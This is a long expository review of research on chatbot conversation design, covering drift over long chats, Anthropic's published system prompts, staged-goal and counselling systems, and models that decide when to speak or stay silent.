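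### What happens in long conversations

An instruction that works in the first few replies may have less influence later. The system prompt stays in the context window, but it makes up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. The model also continues from its own earlier replies, so if those were long and full of advice, the next one is more likely to be too.

*More than Chit-Chat* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024), an early measurement of this drift, tested GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, all long since superseded. Each model had the same one-line system prompt describing a friendly companion making casual small talk. Three volunteers had 50 typed conversations with each model, averaging about ten messages. Two research assistants then rated every message, from both the volunteers and the models, without knowing who had written it.

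The models were poor at small talk from the outset. On a scale from 1 (very concise) to 5 (very wordy), they averaged 4.55 and the volunteers 1.23. The raters also scored each message from 0 to 1 for how much it tried to help and how much it invited the other person to say more. The models averaged 0.31 for helping, while the volunteers never offered help. For inviting the other person to say more, the models averaged 0.16 and the volunteers 0.40.

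As the conversations went on, the models' replies became wordier by about a tenth of a point per message, or roughly one point over a whole chat. They also became more specific, more informative, less coherent and less directed at the other person. Offers of help increased by only 0.005 per message. The models had been offering help all along, rather than starting out as companions and turning back into assistants.

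The study does not establish that the prompt was losing its effect. Conversations tend to get more detailed as they go on, and Ramnauth and colleagues did not compare these chats with chats in which they repeated the instruction partway through. The volunteers' comments describe opposite problems with replies that came from the same short prompt. One volunteer found a conversation hard to follow because the chatbot asked so many questions in a single reply, several of them about learning the piano. Others had nothing to respond to when the chatbot wished them a good weekend and offered further help.

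The researchers concluded that a fixed prompt cannot keep up with small talk, so they added a second copy of GPT-3.5 as an observer. A program measured the length, sentiment, specificity and coherence of each reply, along with its similarity to words such as "help" and "assist". If a reply strayed slightly, the observer let it through and sent the speaking model a correction for its next reply, such as to aim for a lighter tone. If it strayed badly, the observer could make the model rewrite it up to three times. In 50 new typed conversations, the observer sent a correction after 42.4% of the replies and had the model rewrite 5.6%.

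The replies came closer to the volunteers' on all four measures, but the observer enforced those same measures, so this mainly shows that the corrections took effect. The next test is better evidence. Twenty-five people talked aloud with Jibo, a small table-top robot, which ran GPT-3.5 with and without the observer. Without it, 21 complained about the replies, and one said the robot "only cared about giving me help". With it, 23 called the conversation relevant, human-like or natural. A hundred online raters watched videos of five pairs of these conversations and scored the observer version 1.5 points higher for naturalness on a ten-point scale.

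This design appeals to builders because the instruction depends on what the chatbot has just said, though it needs an extra model and adds some delay. It made the robot more casual but not more curious, because none of the observer's measures concerned interest in the other person. One measure may even have worked against curiosity, since Ramnauth and colleagues consider vagueness desirable in small talk, whereas a good follow-up question usually picks up something specific.

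Large developers also expect instructions to weaken. Anthropic publishes the instructions for its Claude chat apps on a page called *System prompts*, and the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 state that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". To counter this, Anthropic's software can add a reminder to the end of the user's message, next to the text the model is about to answer. Builders can do the same with a short version of their own conditions. A reminder to "be curious" would make the chatbot ask more questions again without giving it a reason to ask any of them.

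### What Anthropic has written

These published prompts show how Anthropic has revised its wording over more than two years. They apply to the Claude website and mobile apps. Developers who use the same models through Anthropic's API do not get these prompts and have to write their own.

| Model | Passage on curiosity towards the user | Limit on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Yes | The single most relevant follow-up |
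| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | Yes | One short question per reply |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 (August–October 2025) | No | One per reply |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | No | One per reply |
| Claude Opus 5 (July–November 2026) | Yes | One per reply |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | No | None |

The prompt for Sonnet 3.5 describes Claude as intellectually curious and as someone who enjoys hearing what people think. It describes good conversation as responding to the information provided and "asking specific and relevant questions, showing genuine curiosity". It also instructs Claude to avoid "peppering the human with questions" and not to end every reply with one.

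For Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic kept the passage on curiosity and added the most explicit permission to take the initiative found in any of these prompts. Claude "can lead or drive the conversation", suggest topics, take the discussion in new directions and show interest in the subject for its own sake. But later in the prompt, Anthropic also told Claude to give the shortest possible answer and avoid tangential information unless it is absolutely critical. A new topic is nearly always tangential to the user's last request, so the two instructions usually conflict, and the prompt does not specify which takes priority.

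The prompts for Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 contain neither the passage on curiosity nor the permission to lead. They still state that Claude "doesn't always ask questions" and tries to ask no more than one at a time. The Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 versions add that Claude should try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification, which fits what Borah and colleagues later found people prefer.

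In 2026 the wording began to differ between models. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of its documentation, includes the June prompt for Fable 5, which contains nothing about curiosity towards the user. The prompt tells Claude never to ask the person to keep talking, and not to try to get another message from someone who is ready to leave.

In July, Anthropic restored the old passage almost word for word in the prompt for Opus 5 (Indonesian edition, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and it is still there in the 9 November version. By 30 October, Anthropic had also added that Claude should generally not quote or paraphrase what the user has written, because this can seem rude. This matters to anyone who tells a chatbot to pick up on details, because a model can comply by repeating a detail back, which shows that it has processed the message but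 gives the user nothing new.

The September prompt for Fable 5.1 changed direction again. The German edition, Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), drops the limit of one question per reply and the paragraph against encouraging people to keep talking to Claude. It keeps the rule about letting users leave and still has no passage on curiosity.

Willison (2025) suggests in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that a system prompt can be read as a list of things the model used to do before its developer told it not to. On that reading, a developer can delete a line once the model no longer needs it, so a deletion doesn't necessarily mean the line failed. For example, *Comparing system prompts across Claude versions* (2025) reports that the Sonnet 3.7 prompt contained short fixes for well-known mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word. Anthropic removed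 them for Claude 4, and the new model correctly counted the Rs in "strawberry" without them.

Anthropic may have removed the lines on curiosity for the same reason, if training had already given the models that manner. It may equally have found that the lines led the models to ask too many questions. It restored them for Opus 5 but not for Fable 5.1, which suggests that whether they help depends on the model. The published text is also incomplete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a tool missing from its published prompt, and the model described further blocks of instructions, including notes on memory, that the apps add when particular features are on.

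The limit on questions has lasted longer than the passage encouraging curiosity. The limit appears in every prompt in the table except the one for Fable 5.1, while the passage on curiosity appears in only three. If Willison's reading is right, asking too many questions was the more persistent problem.

The passage describes a good conversationalist and leaves the model to decide what such a person would do next. That may be enough for a model whose training already supplies the judgement. For other models, it is a longer way of writing "be curious", and builders who copy it into their own prompt still need to state the conditions.

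### Where a prompt is enough

Prompting has succeeded when the setting gave the chatbot a reason to ask questions. *Rapport-Building Dialogue Strategies for Deeper Connection* (Baihaqi, García Contreras and colleagues, Interspeech 2025) tested two rapport prompts on CommU, a small talking robot. Twenty young adults in Japan each talked with four versions of it, for up to 28 turns, about places they dreamed of visiting.

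The older prompt told the model to use praise, stories, jokes and self-disclosure, and to keep the conversation going with open-ended and short questions. In earlier use, the prompt had failed with passive people, whose short answers gave the robot little to respond to, and the robot began to repeat itself. The researchers suspected that the prompt contained too many commands for the model to tell which mattered.

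They therefore reorganised the prompt under six headings: context, objective, style, tone, audience and response format. The new version asked for follow-up questions and details suited to the user's interests. It also included two sample conversations showing *aizuchi*, the brief interjections Japanese listeners use to show they are paying attention. The researchers ran both prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

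| Prompt | Model | Conversations that stalled | Similarity between conversations | Rapport score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | GPT-4o | 0 | 7.48% | 3.49 |
| Old | GPT-4o | 7 | 11.97% | 2.44 |
| New | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 8.26% | 2.53 |
| Old | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 11.83% | 1.44 |

The similarity figures measure how alike the robot's conversations with different people were. This comes close to measuring scripted behaviour, because a robot that follows a fixed routine will have much the same conversation with everyone. The new prompt lowered the similarity with both models. Participants also scored rapport by comparing the four versions, and the new prompt raised those scores by about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o did.

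The new prompt did not prevent stalls by itself. With GPT-3.5 Turbo there were four stalls under each prompt, though they came later with the new one, at turn 21 on average instead of turn 15. One exchange shows how the better model, GPT-4o, helped. When a participant wanted to see baseball in the United States, GPT-4o suggested New York for the Yankees or Boston for the Red Sox, while GPT-3.5 Turbo asked where else the person would like to go. Both replies followed the instruction to ask a follow-up question, but only GPT-4o's drew on the participant's interest in baseball.

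Participants also said a little more to the robot that combined the new prompt with GPT-4o, averaging 413 characters per conversation, compared with 360 for the old prompt on the same model. Baihaqi and colleagues count this as greater self-disclosure, but someone can talk at length about baseball without revealing anything personal. The experiment also changed the headings, instructions and examples all at once, so it cannot show which of them helped. A builder who copies only the six headings may not get the same result.

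The topic probably accounts for much of the result. Everyone had come to talk about travel, so a question about a destination fit at almost any point, and frequent questions did little harm. The researchers also knew in advance who the users were and what they would discuss, and could write both into the prompt. The woman with the flat loaf had not come to talk about herself, so questions at the same rate would have interrupted her.

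## Breaking the relationship into staged goals

Unlike the travel robot's users, users of a companion app do not arrive with a subject to discuss, and telling the chatbot to be curious does not give the conversation a direction. Builders who want a chatbot to get to know someone therefore often write out how an acquaintance tends to develop and have the chatbot work through it as a list of staged goals.

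Staged goals make a chatbot pursue its aims, but the pursuit tends to be noticeable. *Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics* (Sato, Baba et al., 2025) found that language models usually learned what they were instructed to learn about a user. They almost never did so without sending a message that raters found out of place.

### How a staged system runs

A staged system needs a list of aims, a test for when the user has met each one, an instruction for each stage, and a rule for moving on. A simple version for a companion app might look like this:

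| Stage | Instruction to the model | The aim is met when | Replies allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greet the user and find out how their day has gone | The user describes their day | 2 |
| 2 | Find out what the user enjoys | The user names an interest | 3 |
| 3 | Find out about the user's family | The user mentions a relative | 3 |

Each time the user writes, a program checks the message against the current stage's test. If the message passes, or the chatbot has used up its replies for that stage, the program moves to the next stage. It then puts the current stage's instruction into the model's prompt, and the model writes a reply. Without the limit on replies, the chatbot could keep asking a quiet user about their day indefinitely.

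Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSAGE*, give an exact version of such a test. Their experimental counsellor conducts a first session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy that works on the links between thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Each stage *i* has a written goal, *g*, and the program scores the client's latest message, *r*, against it:

> G(i, r) = similarity(g, r) + entailment(g, r), rescaled to run from 0 to 1

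Similarity measures how close the message is in meaning to the goal. Entailment is a second model's estimate of the probability that the message implies the goal. The counsellor moves on when G reaches 0.8 or the stage hits its turn limit, which ranges from 2 for the greeting to 10 for the harder stages.

The formula includes the second term because a message can be on topic without meeting the goal. Suppose the goal is for clients to report their mood, and one writes, "I don't know how I feel." Similarity might be 0.9 and entailment 0.1. If the program rescales by halving the sum, G is 0.5 and the counsellor stays on the same goal. A client who writes that they have felt low all week might score 0.9 on both, so G is 0.9 and the counsellor moves to the next goal.

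Suppose a man tells the companion app that he spent the afternoon mending an accordion his sister found at a flea market. The chatbot greets him, calls it a lovely project and asks how the rest of his day has been. He answers that it was quiet because the bellows took hours. He has described his day, so the program moves to the second stage and the chatbot asks what he enjoys doing in his free time. He writes, "This, mostly." The test requires a named interest, and "this" doesn't name one, so the chatbot asks whether he prefers music or sport. He says music. The third stage begins, and the chatbot asks whether he has any brothers or sisters, even though he mentioned his sister in his first message.

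The conversation turns into an interview when the chatbot asks about his free time, because he has already told it how he spent the afternoon. His first message mentioned an interest and a relative, which met two of the three aims before the chatbot wrote anything. The program did not register this because it checks only the latest message, and only against the current aim. A person with the same aims might have asked who was going to play the accordion, which follows from what he said and could lead to his music or his sister.

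A better program would check each message against every goal and skip the goals already met. The user would no longer get repeated questions, but any remaining questions would still come in the order the designer chose.

### Steps within a single reply

Earlier work on planning looked at smaller units than a whole relationship. In 2023, Deng and colleagues studied prompts that have a model reason about its goal before it replies. An earlier version of the paper by Sato and colleagues cites that work as finding that language models had made natural changes of topic feasible but struggled when a conversation required complex planning.

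*Redefining Proactivity for Information Seeking Dialogue* (2024) describes a method for writing single replies to factual questions. The model first answers the question, then finds a related piece of information that the answer left out. It either adds this to the reply as a remark or asks whether the user would like to hear it. Each step has its own prompt, and its output feeds into the next step.

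The researchers tried this on Falcon-40B, an open model now long out of date. When the prompt had no examples, an automatic classifier accepted 73% of the offers the model wrote from an ordinary instruction and 88% of those it wrote in three steps. For added remarks, the figures were 52% and 86%. The steps mattered less once the prompt included three worked examples, which raised the acceptance rates for the ordinary instruction to 92% for offers and 79% for remarks.

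The additions also kept simulated users talking. With plain answers, 94% of 50 simulated conversations ended after one exchange. This fell to 34% when the model added a remark and 22% when it offered more information. However, real users, unlike simulated ones, have other things to do, and the model often repeated its additions. GPT-4 largely avoided this over four exchanges. The researchers applied the recipe to every reply, but note that not every reply in real use would warrant an addition.

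The recipe gives the chatbot some initiative but no interest in the user. Its rules forbid questions that ask the user for information, so the chatbot could tell the man with the accordion something about bellows but could not ask him who was going to play.

### Learning one fact without being abrupt

Sato and colleagues simplified the problem of staged goals to a single goal. Their chatbot had to talk about one subject, such as fishing, while finding out the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the user had high-end earphones. They assigned subjects and questions independently, so the two often had no obvious connection. They gave the chatbot eight messages after a fixed greeting and instructed it to stay on the subject.

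Two hundred people recruited online played the users. To protect their privacy, each spoke as an invented person and kept to a few facts about that person. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and human speakers each played the chatbot's part in 50 chats. The models had instructions to bring up the question naturally and avoid abrupt messages, but also to keep trying until they had a clear answer.

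Three raters who had not taken part scored each of the chatbot's messages for abruptness. A message passed if at least two of them thought most people would not find it abrupt, and a chat passed only if all its messages did. Three other raters judged whether each chat revealed the answer. The table gives the percentage of chats that met each standard.

| Speaker | Learned the fact | No abrupt message | Both |
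|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 88 | 20 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 22 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92 | 6 | 2 |

The human speakers did no better than GPT-4o, so the task is hard. The standard is also strict, because one bad message fails the whole chat. If 17% of messages were abrupt and they fell at random, only about 23% of chats would get through eight messages without one, which is close to GPT-4o's result. Each speaker had 50 chats, so 12% is six chats and 2% is one.

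All three models date from 2024, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often current models would make the same mistakes. The human result should stay relevant for longer, because people will probably always find it awkward to steer a chat about fishing towards earphones.

### Four kinds of abrupt message

Of the 150 chats with a model, 132 contained at least one abrupt message. Sato and colleagues sorted the first one in each of these chats into four types.

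| What the chatbot did | Chats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the question out of nowhere | 30 | In a chat about fairy tales, it asked whether the user was physically active. |
| Invented a strained connection | 38 | In a chat about tattoos, it likened tattoo care to morning coffee, then asked whether the user drank coffee. |
| Found a natural connection, then concentrated on the question | 50 | In a chat about motorcycles, it moved from riding as a way to clear the head to how the user unwinds after a long day. |
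| Continued after it had the answer | 14 | The user mentioned swimming on a trip, and it asked whether they had enjoyed the swimming. |

The first two types would be odd in any conversation, but the examples of the other two would not. The user had just written that riding helped them cool off, so asking how they unwind is an ordinary follow-up. It counts as abrupt because the assigned subject was motorcycles. The ratings therefore measure departures from an assigned subject as well as clumsiness, and users who were free to change the subject would probably object less often.

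### Teaching a model to notice

A model that screens its own messages before sending them may miss most of the abrupt ones. When the researchers had GPT-4o rate messages on the same scale as the human raters, it flagged only 26.5% of the abrupt messages, though 82.6% of the messages it flagged were abrupt.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the human ratings of 872 messages and tested it on other chats. It caught 87.4% of the abrupt messages, and 89.5% of those it flagged were abrupt. Before fine-tuning, it had missed nearly three-quarters of the abrupt messages. Sato and colleagues conclude that models write abrupt messages that they could recognise as abrupt if someone first aligned their judgement with people's. A builder who only adds "check that your message is not abrupt" to the prompt is relying on the model's judgement without that alignment.

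Putting examples in the prompt is a substitute for fine-tuning that takes fewer resources. In a separate test, GPT-4o caught 71% of abrupt messages when given fifteen rated examples, but nearly four in ten of the messages it flagged were not abrupt.

GPT-4o could tell without training whether it had already learned the fact. When asked to infer the user's answer from a chat, or to state that it could not, it agreed with the human raters in 88% of cases. The chatbots that kept pursuing the answer after they had it probably did so because the instruction to get it was still in their prompt.

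The obvious fix is to remove that instruction once the user has met the aim. After each user message, a program has a model check whether the answer is clear. If it is, the chatbot's later prompts mention only the subject of the chat. Sato and colleagues added a second fix, in which the trained detector checks each draft and the model rewrites any that seem abrupt. They then collected 450 more chats with six models, using both fixes. The success rate ranged from 10% for GPT-4o to 27% for Claude 3 Opus. These figures can't be compared with those from the first round, because only one person rated each chat for abruptness and a message passed only if the detector agreed.

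### Letting the aim go

The researchers looked for common features in the 103 successful chats from the two rounds. Most of these chats linked the subject to the question in a plausible way. In one about national parks, the chatbot had to find out whether the user liked funk. It asked whether the user explored the trails after lunch, and then whether they took music on their walks and rides. The user volunteered that they liked funk. The question about trails was a "cushion", a message that prepares the way for the real question. Most successful chats had no cushion, and only three of the 35 that the researchers checked for cushions had more than one.

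Giving a reason for a question also helped. The researchers had GPT-4o add a reason to 34 abrupt questions that lacked one, and the detector then passed 38% of them.

Sato and colleagues based their final system's procedure on these observations. Before the chat, a model prepares several ways to connect the subject with the question. At each turn, the system checks whether it has the answer, and if so it just chats. Otherwise, it drafts several versions of the question, several cushions, a reply from the ordinary prompt and a safe reply that ignores the question. The trained detector scores the drafts, and the system sends the best version of the question that passes. If none does, it tries the cushions, then the ordinary reply, then the safe one.

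The researchers compared this system with two that used only a prompt, again testing each with GPT-4o and human users in 50 chats. One prompt contained the original instructions. The other added everything the researchers had learned from the successful chats, including the advice to stop once the chatbot had its answer. The figures are percentages of chats.

| Version | Learned the fact | No abrupt message | Both |
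|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 74 | 38 | 16 |
| Instructions with added advice | 92 | 22 | 18 |
| Final system | 50 | 82 | 40 |

The advice made the chatbot better at getting the answer, but more of its chats contained an abrupt message.

The final system more than doubled the success rate, largely because it could give up. It learned the fact in half its chats, but 20 of those 25 were free of abrupt messages, compared with 8 of 37 under the original instructions. In 36% of the turns in which it drafted the question, the detector rejected every version. A staged system that must complete its list would have to send one of those drafts anyway.

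The users were playing invented people, so they had nothing personal at stake. A real user might be more reluctant to answer, or more willing to talk about something that mattered to them. The raters also did not take part in the conversations, and may react differently from people who did.

### Counselling in stages

Researchers have built some of the most elaborate staged chatbots for counselling, where therapists already have written protocols. Four of these systems show the effects of loosening the order of the stages.

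DeepSAGE is the strictest because the chatbot cannot return to an earlier stage. Its eleven stages run from greeting the client and setting an agenda to reviewing homework and asking for feedback. Within each stage, a small model trained by reinforcement learning chooses what the next reply should do, such as clarify something or offer support, and a language model then writes the reply.

Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSAGE with two simpler setups in sessions with simulated clients. In one, the prompt contained the whole protocol and the model decided when to move on. In the other, a program supplied one stage at a time but did not choose an intention. With clients who had an anxiety disorder, the average score for meeting the stage goals was 0.48 for the whole protocol, 0.78 for one stage at a time and 0.85 for DeepSAGE. DeepSAGE also needed about 46 messages per session, compared with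 65 for one stage at a time.

A program therefore seems to work through a list of goals more reliably than a model that has to track its own progress. The comparison favours the program, though, because the researchers measured success with the same score that the program uses to decide when to move on. The program can also move on before the client has met the goal. In a test of different settings, the turn limit forced 39% of the moves under the settings the researchers chose.

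*PSY-STEP* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) fixes the order in advance only for the opening interview, when the counsellor does not yet know what is wrong. The model then writes a plan of five to seven actions for that client. Before each reply, it decides whether to repeat the current action or move to the next, and it may not skip any.

They compared versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the planning components, using simulated clients and an LLM judge that scored skills from 0 to 6. Planning raised the score for choosing a suitable strategy from 3.15 to 4.69, and the score for guiding clients to examine their thoughts from 4.14 to 5.00. Interpersonal effectiveness rose only from 5.64 to 5.81. That score had little room to improve, but the result still suggests that planning improves therapeutic technique more than rapport.

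*Structured Dialogue System for Mental Health* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes SuDoSys, a system that follows a World Health Organization guide to helping people manage problems. At each turn, the model decides whether to return to the previous stage, stay or advance. It also keeps notes on what the client has said about each topic, and the notes from earlier stages remain in its prompt. With such notes, the companion chatbot would have had a record of the accordion and the sister.

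Twenty students played clients and rated SuDoSys 3.8 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 3.4 for the same model with an ordinary counselling prompt. They rated it lower for empathy, at 3.5 against 3.8. With so few raters, either difference could be due to chance.

*CAMI* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to abandoning a fixed order. Its chatbot practises motivational interviewing, a method that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. The chatbot estimates how ready the client is to change and explores a tree of topics, with five broad ones such as health and relationships at the top and 59 specific ones at the bottom. It goes into more detail if the client responds well to a topic, and otherwise tries a neighbouring topic or returns to a broader one.

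| System | Order | Measure | Ordinary prompt or no plan | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSAGE | Eleven stages, forwards only | Stage goals met (0–1) | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| PSY-STEP | Fixed interview, then a plan for the client | Choice of strategy (0–6) | 3.15 | 4.69 |
| SuDoSys | Stages, with the option to go back | Coherence (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| CAMI | Follows the client's interest through a tree | Clients motivated to change | 31.5% | 53.1% |

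The measures differ too much for the table to show which order is best. CAMI provides the best evidence that following the client's interest helps, because its success rate fell to 38.4% when the researchers removed the topic tree. But they built the tree partly from the same collection of counselling sessions that supplied the simulated clients, so it may have covered those clients' concerns better than it would cover other people's.

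Yang and colleagues found that even with the looser order, almost every reply from CAMI contained a question. Skilled human counsellors made 1.28 reflections for every question they asked, where a reflection restates or interprets what the client has said. CAMI made 0.56 when it ran on GPT-4o, three times the rate with the ordinary prompt. Experts who read its sessions criticised the number of questions, and so did experts who read DeepSAGE's. Loosening the order changes what a chatbot asks about, but the chatbot still needs a way to respond without asking a question.

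### What users notice

Most of these results come from simulated clients, who don't get bored or resent repeating themselves. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) tested a staged chatbot on 100 employees of a large American technology company. The chatbot was designed for cognitive reappraisal, which means changing how one interprets an event to change how one feels about it. Each employee discussed a stressful situation at work.

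The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and asked eleven questions in a fixed order. The first seven asked people about the situation, their thoughts, their feelings and what they did as a result. The last four encouraged them to see the situation differently, for example as a challenge instead of a threat. To keep the conversation from feeling mechanical, the builders prompted the model to respond naturally, acknowledge what the person had said, ask for more when an answer was vague and avoid repeating itself.

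Some participants still noticed the script. One said the chatbot "wanted to ask certain questions as opposed to engage in conversation". Another called it "not human" because the flow seemed predetermined. A third disliked the constant additional questions and felt they had already answered some of them.

The list itself makes this repetition likely. The second question is about the most troubling part of the situation, and the fourth is about the most troubling thought. Someone who explains a problem fully in their first answer may well have covered both. For the seventh, the person has to retype their account under the headings trigger, thought, feeling and behaviour. The repetition has a therapeutic purpose, but the user may not know that.

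Other participants said the same structure helped them organise their thoughts, and one compared it to journaling with more structure. Average stress about the situation fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale. The study had no control group, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues cannot tell how much of the drop came from the sequence and how much from simply writing about the problem. They also heard only from people who finished, so their results leave out anyone who quit because they found the script unbearable.

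Participants also disagreed about the length. One with a simple problem thought it did not need so many turns, while another wanted a longer period of getting to know each other first, so no single list could have satisfied both.

### Why the stages show

In ordinary conversation, both people can usually see why a new question comes up. One person mentions a sister, for example, and the other asks about her. A staged system often asks a new question because the user has just met a goal they can't see. The conversation is therefore most likely to feel scripted when the system moves from one stage to the next, even if the model words the change well.

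A builder can reduce the problem by giving each aim a condition instead of a place in a sequence. "Ask about family if the user mentions a relative" might not apply for a week, but when it does, the user will understand why the chatbot is asking. This applies the conditional instruction from the previous section to each aim. Some aims will go unmet, which the design of the final system in the fishing experiment also allowed.

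Users also look for the purpose behind a question. When a chatbot compares tattoo care to coffee and then asks about coffee, the comparison makes the chatbot's purpose more obvious. A more natural disguise might work better, but it is unclear whether the chatbot should hide its purpose at all. The prompt in that experiment instructed the models to get their answers "naturally and subtly". Sato and colleagues state that real systems of this kind must have the user's consent.

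The third fault, asking for what the user has already said, is the easiest to fix. The 88% agreement with human raters suggests that even a 2024 model could usually detect whether the user had answered a question when a program made it check. The check has to cover the whole conversation and all the remaining aims. Its result also has to change the next prompt, because a model that has recorded that the user has a sister will still ask about siblings if its instructions require it.

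### Where a fixed order helps

A fixed order suits conversations in which people have come to answer questions. In the stress study, later steps depended on earlier ones, because it is hard to reconsider a thought before identifying it. A fixed order makes similar sense in interviews and health checks. Sato and colleagues mention systems that ask older people prepared questions during casual chat and pass the answers to doctors who diagnose dementia. Leaving out a question because it did not come up naturally could make such a check useless. If the user knows the purpose, the chatbot can ask openly, without forcing a connection to fishing.

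The same applies to the list of personal questions that brought strangers closer in the laboratory, since both people had agreed to it. A companion app could offer something similar as a game, but it becomes a problem when the app presents the questions as spontaneous interest.

Even a structured session needs a way to leave its structure, for example when a client is in crisis. Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSAGE with messages about suicide, abuse and acute panic. Its policy consistently selected identifying the client's unhelpful thoughts, because none of its seven intentions covered referring someone to emergency help. The researchers say that nobody should deploy it with real users in its current form.

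## Adding timing, memory and something to say

A condition such as "ask about family if the user mentions a relative" takes effect only when the user writes, and only while the mention is still in the context window. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot on Monday that she is giving a talk to a beekeeping society on Thursday evening about a hive she lost last winter. She worries that someone will ask why she didn't treat it for mites. On Friday morning, an acquaintance might ask how the talk went.

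For the chatbot to do the same, a program has to run the model on Friday and give it a record of Monday's conversation. The message also has to contain something she would be glad to read.

### Timers and events

The simplest way to make a chatbot start a conversation is to use a timer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes a feature that does research each night based on the user's stored memories, chat history and feedback, then presents the results as cards the next day. The schedule doesn't depend on the user, so the cards arrive whether or not there is much to report.

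An event trigger prompts a message when something happens, such as an email arriving, a price changing or a stored date passing, so the user can usually see why the message came when it did. Some products combine both methods. Dots, the agents OpenAI launched in September 2026, can review a user's connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*).

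A timer or an event can trigger the model to write a message, but it can't determine whether the message is worth sending. The system also needs a way to judge each message before sending it and discard any that aren't good enough.

### Scoring a remark before sending it

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, built such a system for group chats, where participants must keep deciding whether to speak. In the chats they examined, 95% of messages were open for anyone to answer. GPT-4o predicted the next speaker correctly 69.7% of the time when a message was meant for a particular person, but only 12.1% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was open. The researchers concluded that the next speaker depends largely on who has something to say, which can't be determined from the transcript.

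The researchers therefore asked people why they speak. Twenty-four participants chatted in groups of three on the messaging app Slack, then went through the transcripts and explained each decision to contribute or hold back. They most often cited relevance to their own knowledge, interests or experience, with 77 mentions. Participants also spoke up when something was missing or unclear, and held back to give others room or to avoid repeating a point. The researchers turned eight such considerations into criteria for a model.

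Their system, Inner Thoughts, works in five steps:

1. A new message, or ten seconds without one, starts the process.
2. A program retrieves stored notes related to the latest message.
3. The model writes several possible remarks of under 15 words each. The researchers call these thoughts, but they are simply text that the other participants don't see.
4. The model gives reasons for and against making each remark, then rates it from 1 to 5.
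5. If the latest message was open to everyone and the best remark scores above a threshold, the chatbot makes it. If none does, the chatbot stays silent or, at some settings, occasionally offers a quick reaction.

The score also rises with the time since the chatbot last spoke:

> score = average rating × 1.02ⁿ, where n is the number of steps since the chatbot last spoke

Suppose the model is evenly split between rating a remark 3 and rating it 4, so the average is 3.5, and the score rises with each step of silence. The chatbot can make the remark after two steps if the threshold is 3.59, because the score has reached 3.64, but it has to wait eight steps if the threshold is 4.09. Liu and colleagues included the increase because they assumed that people feel more need to speak the longer they have been quiet. However, the score rises even though the remark hasn't improved, so a mediocre remark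 can pass the threshold after enough silence.

The system can also save a remark until it fits. In one simulated chat, a remark about a morning run was off topic, so the chatbot held it back until the others started talking about the weather and outdoor activities. A staged system would have brought up the run when its turn came.

To test the method, the researchers generated 100 conversations between AI participants. Half used Inner Thoughts, and half used a model that predicted the next speaker and wrote each reply from a fixed character description. Ten people each watched five pairs of conversations and chose the Inner Thoughts version as more natural 82% of the time. But the versions differed in what the AI participants said as well as when they spoke, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

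In a second test, six pairs of people chatted with the system at three settings. Six of the 12 preferred the version that spoke whenever it had something relevant to say, four preferred the one that talked almost constantly, and two preferred the one that spoke only when a remark scored highly. Seven rated this last version worst, and one complained that it responded when addressed but was "otherwise disengaged".

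A builder who worries about annoying users could therefore make a chatbot too quiet. But these were ten-minute social chats that people had already joined. A message to someone's phone interrupts whatever they are doing, so the threshold for sending one should probably be higher. Liu and colleagues set their threshold by trial and error, and the chatbot still sometimes missed a chance to speak or interrupted abruptly.

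### Training a model to stay silent

In *DiscussLLM*, Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make the decision directly. They used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to write 88,000 group discussions based on questions from Yahoo! Answers. In each discussion, an AI participant speaks once, for example to correct an error or define a concept. In one, people wonder why 911 is the American emergency number. Two of them connect it with the *Titanic*, and the AI participant corrects them.

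The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these discussions. After each human message, the model had to produce either a contribution or a special marker for silence. They also built a version in which a much smaller model decides whether to speak and runs the larger one only when needed.

| Version | Stayed silent when it should | Unwanted interruptions per 20 such turns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 81.7% | 3.7 |
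| One fine-tuned model | 96.6% | 0.7 |
| Small model decides, large model writes | 93.2% | 1.4 |

The small model made its decision about five times as fast as the large one and used about a thirtieth of the memory, which matters for a chatbot that has to check every message.

The figures cover only turns where silence was correct, so a model that never spoke would score 100%. Patel and colleagues don't report how often their models spoke when they should have. A language model also wrote every opening for the AI participant, and those openings may be easier to recognise than real ones. Still, training on examples worked better than a prompt at getting models to hold back, as it did with the detector for abrupt messages in the fishing experiment.

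All five kinds of contribution in the training data supply or organise information. A model trained on them might learn when to correct a beekeeper's facts, but it would have no examples of asking how her talk went.

### Storing a fact and finding it again

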